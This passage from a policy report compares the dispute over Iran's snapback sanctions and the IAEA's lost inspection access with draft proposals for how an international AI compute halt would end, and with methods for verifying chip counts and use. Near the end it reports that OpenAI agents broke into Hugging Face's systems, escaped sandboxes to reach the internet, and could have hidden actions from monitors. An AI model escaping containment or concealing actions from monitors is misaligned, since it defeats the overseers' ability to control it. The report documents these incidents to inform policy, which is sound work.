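The European case has a stronger basis in the text than the American one did in 2020. Russia and China also weakened their position a little by voting on 19 September in a procedure they said nobody had validly begun, although Russia objected before the vote.

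### Did Resolution 2231 expire?

After the second vote, Russia's delegate said that there had been no snapback and never would be, and that the resolution would end on 18 October 2025. Paragraph 8 of the resolution does set that expiry date, ten years after Adoption Day. All the resolution's provisions would then end, and the Council would conclude its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue and remove it from its agenda.

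Under paragraph 9, however, the 18 October expiry does not take effect if the old sanctions have already returned through paragraph 12, so both sides' positions are consistent with the text. If the European notification was valid, the sanctions came back three weeks before the expiry date and cancelled it; if not, everything ended on schedule. The dispute over 18 October therefore depends entirely on what happened in September.

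No court has ruled on the dispute. The Council interprets its own resolutions, and its permanent members are on opposite sides. This time the UN Secretariat took a position. France told the Council in July 2026 that the Secretariat had circulated information on the restored sanctions and the committee that oversees them, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. Russia had argued at the start of that meeting that the Secretariat had no mandate on the subject since the previous October. At a meeting on 9 June, Russia's delegate had also accused some members of imposing "fabrications" on the Council, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation* (2026).

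Iran fared worse in 2025 than in 2020, when Guterres declined to act. The important differences were that in 2025 the complaining states still belonged to the deal and most of the Council supported them.

### What each side can block

Russia and China cannot end the restored sanctions, because a new resolution to lift them would need nine votes and would face three Western vetoes. But they can stop the Western powers from making the sanctions work properly through the UN, because nearly every practical step needs their consent. The Western powers can still hold meetings, since a vote on whether to meet is procedural and cannot be vetoed.

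| Date | Question | For, against, abstaining | Could a veto block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4–9–2, failed | Yes, but too few members supported it anyway |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4–9–2, failed | Yes, but too few members supported it anyway |
| March 2026 | Hold a meeting on the sanctions committee | 11–2–2, held | No |
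| July 2026 | Hold the half-yearly meeting on Resolution 2231 | 11–2–2, held | No |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the expert panel on Iran | Russia and China against, failed | Yes |
| 27 October 2026 | Hold a meeting on the IAEA's referral | 11–2–2, held | No |

The five members that joined the Council in January 2026 all voted with the West to hold the July meeting, but this doesn't prove that they accept the legal argument. Liberia said in March that its vote reflected no political alignment. Somalia, which had voted with the West in September 2025, abstained, as did Pakistan, which had supported both drafts in 2025.

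The sanctions committee is named after Resolution 1737 of 2006, consists of all fifteen Council members, and must report every 90 days. By the March meeting it had no chair because Russia and China would not agree to an appointment, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Pakistan complained that the dispute was also delaying the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees and asked members to treat the Iran committee separately. Russia and China had also blocked the Council's entire programme of work for March, as Russia's delegate acknowledged, according to a UN transcript.

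On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years. Eight members abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. The referral does not depend on snapback, since the agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Council regardless of the status of Resolution 2231. But it changed little, because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. Many observers considered it largely symbolic for that reason, according to the AFP report *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*, published by NDTV.

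A day after the referral, Russia and China again rejected the sanctions committee, and an American envoy said that Washington would consult partners about ways to strengthen the sanctions, according to Kossaify. The United States then asked the Council to extend the panel of experts, which investigates violations. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) and Press TV's *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026) both report that Russia and China vetoed the draft on 17 September. Under snapback, no country could veto the return of the sanctions themselves, but the panel's mandate had an end date, and extending it took an ordinary resolution, which could be vetoed.

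By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). Russia and China could veto such a body in the Council, so it would have to be created elsewhere. The United States and ten other countries have done this before, founding their own monitoring team after Russia vetoed the expert panel on North Korea in 2024. A similar team for Iran could gather and publish evidence, but it would speak only for its members, and Russia and China could dismiss it as they dismissed the committee.

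Some of the work of applying sanctions already happens outside the UN. In January 2026 the United States and 40 other countries met in Prague to discuss how to apply the restored resolutions, according to Iran Watch's *Implementation of Iran-Related United Nations Security Council Resolutions* (2026). American sanctions need no international agreement. On 23 November the US Treasury blacklisted about two dozen money changers and front companies that it accused of moving money for Iran through the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Hong Kong, as the Israeli news site Davar reported.

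### How the verifier lost access

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, one day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The agency stopped its verification work at once and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. These dates come from a Persian text of his report of 13 November 2026, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

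The Cairo agreement was meant to bring the inspectors back and set procedures for every declared site, but it lasted ten weeks. On 20 November 2025 the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran wrote the same day that the agreement was over.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more sites. In July Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's under-secretary-general for political affairs, told the Council that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge across all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities. The agency thought it could never restore the record for centrifuges, their key parts, heavy water and ore concentrate. Even if inspectors returned and counted every centrifuge they were shown, they could not tell how many Iran had made in the meantime.

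The most urgent gap concerns the uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, because the estimate of 440.9 kg dates from 13 June 2025. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports Grossi's statement to the Council on 27 October 2026. He said satellites and other remote monitoring had detected no attempt to repair the bombed sites, but were no substitute for access. Inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant at Esfahan that Iran declared just before the strikes. Iran had agreed to a visit, but the bombing prevented it, and Iran has refused every request since.

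The one exception is the Bushehr power plant, which the bombing spared and where Iran has cooperated. Iran's atomic energy organisation worked with the agency on equipment for checking spent fuel before it goes into dry storage, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). But Bushehr was never the main worry, because Iran cannot enrich uranium there.

In its November report, the agency wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). It has not found that Iran diverted anything, but it cannot give the assurance it gives for most countries, so neither Iran's accusers nor its defenders have evidence. Grossi asked for gradual technical steps towards normal inspections, accepting in practice that full access would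 not return at once.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November. They quoted Grossi's view that no technical obstacle keeps the inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

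Grossi is right about the law, because Iran's safeguards agreement has no clause that lets it shut out inspectors after an attack. Iran's distrust is still understandable. Its declared enrichment plants were under inspection when Israel and the United States bombed them, and in late October 2026 Trump said in a television interview that he was deciding whether to make a deal with Iran or "finish them off". But uncertainty about the uranium gives Iran's enemies a reason to strike again, so keeping inspectors out may not make the country safer.

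### Inspections and relief in the 2026 memorandum

The Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, which was supposed to end the second war, would also have brought the inspectors back. Trump, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, and the prime minister of Pakistan, which had mediated, signed it on 17 June 2026, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026).

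In 2016, sanctions relief followed verified nuclear work, but the memorandum began with relief that did not depend on inspection. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States would lift its naval blockade and waive sanctions so that Iran could sell oil during 60 days of nuclear talks. Much larger economic benefits would come with a final agreement, according to Axios' *READ* (2026).

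The nuclear part left most of the details for later. Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium on a schedule linked to the end of sanctions. The minimum method would be "downblending on site under the supervision of the IAEA", according to the text published by Semafor. Downblending means mixing enriched uranium with uranium that contains little uranium-235 until the enrichment level is low. They also agreed to discuss enrichment, which had been the main subject of the 2015 deal.

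Diluting Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium would make it much harder to use in a bomb, but would not bring Iran back within the 2015 deal's limits. Diluting all 440.9 kg to 3.67 per cent with natural uranium would produce roughly 8.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, more than forty times what the deal allowed. Iran would have to ship most of it abroad, as it did in 2015, or the negotiators would have to accept a far higher ceiling. Inspectors would first have to find and measure the material, and Iran has refused them the access they need.

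A senior American official described the memorandum as "a dial", meaning that Washington would increase the relief if Iran improved its behaviour, according to The Express Tribune's *What's in the MOU* (2026). Relief in stages could suit both sides, since neither would have to trust the other with everything at once. But an American official would decide how much relief to give. The IAEA would supervise the dilution, but its report would no longer trigger the relief, as it did in 2016.

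The memorandum also committed the United States to ending the IAEA board's resolutions on Iran as part of a final deal, according to Fortune (2026). The United States has one of the board's 35 seats, so it could propose this but could not do it alone. Stricker, one of the analysts who had reported the Joint Commission's exemptions in 2016, told Fortune that this amounted to dropping the agency's open questions. The six powers had made a similar promise in 2015 about the inquiry into Iran's past weapons work. Supporters of the memorandum could answer that its promise depended on a final agreement, which might have required Iran to answer the agency's questions first.

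The 60 days of talks began on 18 June, according to Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026), and would have ended in mid-August. In July France accused Iran of breaking the memorandum by attacking ships in the strait and striking Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and Jordan. In late October Trump was still weighing a deal against new strikes. Grossi told the Council that month that his agency had held thorough talks with the American negotiators and their technical teams, but his inspectors were still working only at Bushehr.

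## How do existing proposals say an AI halt should end?

Under the June 2026 memorandum, American officials would have decided how much sanctions relief Iran had earned. The drafters of an AI halt must also choose who decides. They have the harder task of describing what must be true before anyone may train more powerful systems again, and few have tried. The fullest draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has fifteen articles, none of which sets a condition for lifting the cap on computation.

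### An early draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold Scher and colleagues also chose two years later. Developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti and Wasil expected to fall as algorithms improved.

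The draft covers the end of the ban in one sentence. The parties would negotiate to create an international agency, which could lift the cap if it obtained "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built and deployed safely. The same agency would do research on powerful AI systems, so it might have to judge its own work. The IAEA doesn't have this conflict of interest because it doesn't enrich uranium.

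Even if the agency found the compelling evidence and removed the cap, building human-level AI or superintelligence would still be illegal until governments reached a further agreement. A separate clause forbids both, however little computation they need, and the agency has no power to lift that prohibition. A dissatisfied state could leave on six months' notice by citing "extraordinary events", wording borrowed from nuclear treaties.

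### Two governments and no written condition

Scher and colleagues give the decision to an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. The council could admit other members and would act only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and maintain the detailed rules. The council would appoint the body's director-general for four years, renewable once, and could dismiss them at any time. Either member could veto the body's decisions.

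The draft offers two ways to change the cap. The technical body may revise the numbers, including the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and the lower ceiling of 10²³ for further training of existing models, but its revisions can be vetoed. A change to an article's purpose needs a formal amendment, which the council adopts by consensus and other parties can only recommend. The draft doesn't make clear which procedure would apply to raising the cap a thousandfold, since that would change a single number but also defeat the article's purpose. Under either procedure, Washington or Beijing could block a change to the cap on its own.

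The one exception is that the director-general may change the thresholds immediately if "inaction poses a security risk", and the change lasts 30 days unless the council approves it. The wording doesn't rule out a higher cap, though Scher and colleagues presumably had in mind a sudden algorithmic advance, which would call for a lower one. A director-general who believed that a country outside the agreement was about to take the lead could argue that the coalition had to train a better model at once. The council could veto the change, but if it hesitated, 30 days would be enough to finish some training runs.

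The technical body would also test models trained below the cap to learn what a given amount of computation can now achieve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year, so the tests could show that the cap had become too high. They would be much less useful for judging whether it was safe to raise the cap, because nobody would have trained the dangerous systems.

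In the explanatory text, Scher and colleagues suggest four grounds for lifting the restrictions:

- Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, have a record of solving problems over several years.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
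- A globally monitored AI project exists and "proceeds with due caution".

They introduce the list with "may include" and add that leaders might also want progress on unemployment, concentration of power or international stability. They don't say whether all four must hold, who would count as an expert, or how many experts could dissent from a consensus. The treaty text provides only for "unlimited duration" and a review conference every three years. Their institute, MIRI, published a *Summary* in May 2026 that goes through the articles one by one and mentions no condition for ending the halt either.

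The omission can be defended because, if nobody yet knows what would make superintelligence safe, a condition written now would probably be wrong, and companies would start working towards it anyway. But a government that gives up frontier AI will want to know what would end the halt. Scher and colleagues also cite a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that asks for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Requiring public support would give citizens a say that the draft treaty does not, though there would need to be some way of measuring it.

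A single state could leave the agreement on twelve months' notice, but leaving would not free it from the halt. During the notice period it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues recognise that such threats may fail, since North Korea left the NPT and built a bomb despite sanctions. It is even harder to imagine the United States or China dismantling its chip industry after giving notice.

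### What Finke asks of a condition

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts with how the halt would end. Governments would raise a cap on compute in steps, each time after a relaxation condition had been met. In this paper for a workshop at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, he assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed on the cap, while some weaker states remain outside. He also assumes that no signatory can remotely switch off another's chips, so the great powers keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations.

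He looked for models in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly regulate how a state may leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. The survey omits the Iran deal, which was unusual because an inspector's finding could bring forward part of the sanctions relief.

New START, an arms treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a fixed term of ten years, with an option to extend it once by up to five. The two governments used the option in early 2021, days before the treaty was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violating it, and the treaty has since lapsed.

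Finke proposes four criteria for a good relaxation condition. An accurate condition holds only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy its letter or opponents try to block it. A verifiable condition leaves no room for argument about whether it holds. A condition preserves sovereignty if states keep a plausible way out when their own view of the risks changes. It has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully.

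He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He bases this order on the assumptions that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and that they expect large economic gains from developing it safely. I question ranking verifiability third, because rivals who disagree over whether a condition holds may each act on their own answer, as the Security Council's members did over snapback.

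The table gives his grades for seven types of condition, with the criteria in his order of importance. The grades are one author's judgements and are not always consistent. For instance, he rates the precedent for having no condition as low in the text but medium in the table.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
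| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to check, but it expires whether or not the danger has passed. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the wait preparing for a burst of training, and lobbyists would know when to press governments not to renew it.

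A clause allowing withdrawal over extraordinary events lets a state leave without showing that AI has become any safer. Finke wants it only for the case where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. He sets the notice period at four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, to let the signatories stay ahead. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT under such a clause in 2003, and many governments still don't accept that it validly left.

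The absence of AI-related incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, which seems generous given Finke's own objections. He thinks a calm period under the cap is only weak evidence about systems above it, and that someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose. He cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. At that rate, governments would have to decide which incidents were serious enough to count, which would make the condition harder to verify.

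Finke describes a global AI project as one of Scher and colleagues' necessary conditions for ending a halt, but they offered it only as a possible condition. Such a project could balance safety research against progress without a race between companies. However, it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become more powerful than some of the states that founded it. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

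Progress in preparedness is the only type to receive a high grade for accuracy. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. Governments could appoint a council of experts and raise the cap when the council approved, but they would have to decide what to ask it.

Experts might estimate how likely a catastrophe would be over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke's paper proposes ending the agreement if the risk would be substantially lower with it in place. This must be a slip, since a lower risk would be the reason to keep it. Even with the rule corrected, the experts might be more cautious than the governments or care less about unemployment, and governments that expected this might refuse to sign.

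Alternatively, the council could judge whether researchers had solved a published list of problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. This would leave the experts less discretion, but the governments would have to choose the right problems in advance. Finke's candidates range from mathematical proofs about an AI system's behaviour to tests of its resistance to misuse. He doesn't recommend any of them and considers none sufficient alone. He also suggests that each government submit a plan for dealing with advanced AI. It would be easy to check that a plan had been submitted, but this would prove little about whether the plan would work.

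Under the last type, the parties decide later how the halt should end. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments that were unsure how to protect the ozone layer committed mainly to research, and two years later set binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so Finke would apply the limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. He doesn't grade this type for accuracy or verifiability, because both would depend on the conditions the parties eventually wrote.

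### Five years to agree on a condition

Finke recommends a five-year cap, with the conditions for relaxing it to be settled during that time. A new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties accepted them, the organisation would determine whether they had been met. If the parties couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any state could withdraw on four months' notice over extraordinary events, though Finke would drop this clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

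He gives the parties the final say over the conditions so that the organisation can't impose ones that are too lax or too strict. But extending the agreement would also require agreement, so a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal, refuse the extension and wait for the cap to expire. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the cap stays in place during a deadlock, so a government that wanted to hold back its rival could prolong the halt indefinitely.

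Finke mentions a variation in which only some signatories would have to agree. That would stop a small state from blocking the conditions, but if the required signatories included both the United States and China, it wouldn't help when those two disagreed. He doesn't say what should happen if the two extra years end without a result.

The choice between these defaults depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it would probably kill everyone should prefer a halt that continues through a deadlock. A government that is less sure may sign only if it knows the halt will end without anyone's permission. Finke's version is therefore easier to join, but it gives the parties who want to wait a weaker position in the fifth year.

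Five years is also a long time to limit only computation. Finke accepts that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under his cap. If the threefold yearly gain cited by Scher and colleagues continued, the total gain over five years would be 243-fold. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. That is more than twenty times 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that MIRI says GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. The cap might slow this progress, since researchers could not test ideas on large runs. Even so, the cap could become much less effective before anyone voted to lift it.

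A ban on particular abilities would avoid this. Governments could, for example, prohibit systems that copy themselves without human help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Finke thinks such a ban might need no relaxation condition, because it would target the danger directly. But nobody can yet define ability levels that developers couldn't evade. Scher and colleagues also point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

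### No exit clause, or no halt

Some people would deliberately include no way to end a halt. Finke cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants to "close the gates" to human-level general AI and superintelligence, as an example of the view that certain systems should never be built. Finke's own concern about companies gaming a condition for ending the halt gives this view some support, because a permanent halt has no such condition. But he gives this approach a low grade for sovereignty and thinks a state that sees no way out is more likely to cheat.

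Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the parties to a treaty without an exit clause can still end it if all of them consent. One party may also be able to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks a non-signatory being about to overtake the signatories could count as such a change. So leaving out the clause makes the halt harder to end, but it also leaves governments with no agreed standard to apply when they discuss ending it.

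Others oppose a halt altogether. Scher and colleagues answer several of their objections: that society can build defences and adapt, as it has with other dangerous technologies; that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments; and that a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do alignment research itself. OpenAI had a team working to automate alignment research but later disbanded it. Anthropic's Alignment Science team still pursues that goal.

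The objection about automated research matters most for ending a halt. If safety researchers need more capable AI to solve alignment, a cap would stop them from building it, and an agreement that waited for proven alignment methods could last forever. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be misaligned or too weak to solve the problem, and that more capable systems would be more dangerous to build. They would let the technical body approve some runs above the cap, such as those for safety evaluations, unless a council member vetoed them.

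Neither side can settle this in advance. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk, but they don't think anyone can count on it. In Finke's first phase, governments would at least see how well safety research progressed under the cap before they chose the conditions for lifting it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Finke encourages AI companies to develop their existing conditions for releasing a model into conditions for ending a halt. OpenAI faced a similar decision on a much smaller scale that year, when it paused its own training twice.

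In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote in August that it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

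OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model because of cyber risks.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, while smaller training continued. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company first wanted to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that the company had put new safety and security requirements in place for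 the training environment. That explanation concerns how well OpenAI could contain and monitor a model more than how the model would behave if it got out.

In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them.

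Some agents escaped their isolated test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This is a lower standard than having no route at all, and OpenAI both chose the standard and judged that it had been met.

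The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot review of some of OpenAI's safeguards by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. The Reuters report doesn't mention any outside approval of the October restart.

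## What could an independent verifier certify about AI?

An outside verifier could have checked part of what OpenAI relied on when it restarted its training in October 2026. Some conditions for relaxing an AI halt are countable facts, such as how many chips are in a building or how much computation a training run has used. Some are about process, such as whether a company has installed a monitoring system and inspectors have seen it work. Others are judgements, most importantly that a more capable system would be safe to train.

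The IAEA's certificate of January 2016 consisted mostly of countable facts, while its Broader Conclusion is a judgement. If governments let inspectors in, a verifier could soon certify a good deal about declared chips and laboratories, but nobody can yet certify that a more capable system would be safe.

### Counting the declared chips

The simplest method needs no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey from MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a scheme where each country would declare its data centres and list the AI chips in them. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the list and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed between visits. Sampling makes this practical even in a very large hall. If one declared chip in twenty were missing, checking 60 at random would reveal at least one missing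 chip about 95% of the time.

Scher and Thiergart thought that governments could start within a year. The obstacle is political, because foreign inspectors would walk through buildings that might house a state's most valuable research. New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines those factories need.

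Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recount the case in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* and advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs. A stronger check is to have a working chip identify itself with the secret cryptographic key built into it.

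The same key lets a verifier check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the exchange takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is building a version of this check.

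The method works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. A cheat could delay the replies to make a chip's position less certain, or use an unusually fast private line to make the chip seem closer than it is. If someone extracted a chip's key, another machine could answer in its place.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this check highly effective and ready in about a year. Scher and Thiergart gave it two to four years and doubted that existing chips were secure enough. The two pairs assumed different opponents. A check for export controls is useful if it makes smuggling more expensive, but a check for a treaty has to withstand a government with its own chip engineers, physical possession of the chips and billions of dollars to spend on cheating.

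### Finding the undeclared ones

Before 1991 the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme. Chips are easier to hide than enrichment plants. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million or so frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others probably have traceable owners too, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The large data centres that Epoch has located hold only 15 per cent of the total.

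Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers that look too tall for its small building. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

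The table compares their findings with the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The times assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, its peak rate at a precision often used in training. Real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

| Hidden cluster, in H100 equivalents | What might give it away | Time to reach the cap at full speed |
|---|---|---|
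| 100,000 | Enormous power use and cooling plant; difficult to hide, but not impossible | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers and a steady 10-megawatt load | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | Almost nothing: it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |
| 16 | Nothing, since the draft treaty would allow it | 2 years |

A verifier could not certify that nobody had exceeded the cap. A thousand hidden chips could exceed it within a month or so, and satellite images would probably not reveal them. But those chips would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap. A small secret cluster could therefore break the rule long before it caught up with the largest laboratories, unless better algorithms let it catch up sooner.

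In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest two other sources of evidence: the records of companies that supply data centres with equipment, and inspections of suspect buildings for hidden rooms. They also warn that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory. They think searching for secret data centres could be the main method only if verifiers were concerned solely with clusters of more than 50,000 chips.

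If inspectors controlled all new chip production, the hidden stock could not grow, but it would not wear out quickly either. According to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, operators of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre had to replace only about 0.45 per cent a year.

### Checking what the declared chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must establish that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. Training and ordinary use both consist of simple arithmetic, so inspectors learn little from looking briefly at one chip. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the operator shows what its chips were doing for enough of the time that the unexplained remainder is too small for a violation. The table lists the main ways to explain the time, with Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates of how long each would take to prepare.

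| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power and monitor the supply | Any use of the chips | Nothing at that site, but permitted work stops too | Under 1 year |
| Slow the connections between groups of about 128 chips | Training spread across many groups | Training methods that need little communication | Under 1 year |
| Read the power and network use while an inspector reviews the code, then watch for changes | Departures from approved work | Forbidden work with similar readings; code that the operator hid from the inspector | Under 2 years |
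| Re-run samples of a declared job in a data centre both sides trust | False descriptions of a job | Jobs nobody declared | 1–5 years |
| Seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors it | Forbidden operations on the chip itself | Whatever a flaw or deliberate weakness in the box lets through | 2–5 years |

Slow connections between groups of chips are the most promising of these for early use. Training one model on thousands of chips requires constantly exchanging large amounts of data between them, whereas a finished model can answer text questions on a few dozen closely linked chips. Inspectors can therefore limit traffic between groups without seeing the code or stopping people from using existing models. But the limit also obstructs some permitted work, such as services that process video.

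Re-running a job requires more trust, because the operator has to hand over enough code and data to reproduce the work, and these may be among a government's most closely guarded information. The amount of computation a job used can also be disputed. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so an operator may declare a job of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheating operator could falsely claim a similar overhead and use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for undeclared work, which is five times the entire cap in the draft treaty.

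Newer work has not removed the need for access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that methods built into chips have "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic in and out of a cluster, so the two sides need not agree on a processor to trust. Someone would still have to work out from the recording whether the operator kept to the rules.

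Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites than about hidden ones because inspectors at declared sites can insist that the operator switch the chips off if every other method leaves them in doubt. This is technically reliable, but a government might well refuse to shut down data centres that its hospitals and banks depend on.

### Certifying what a company does

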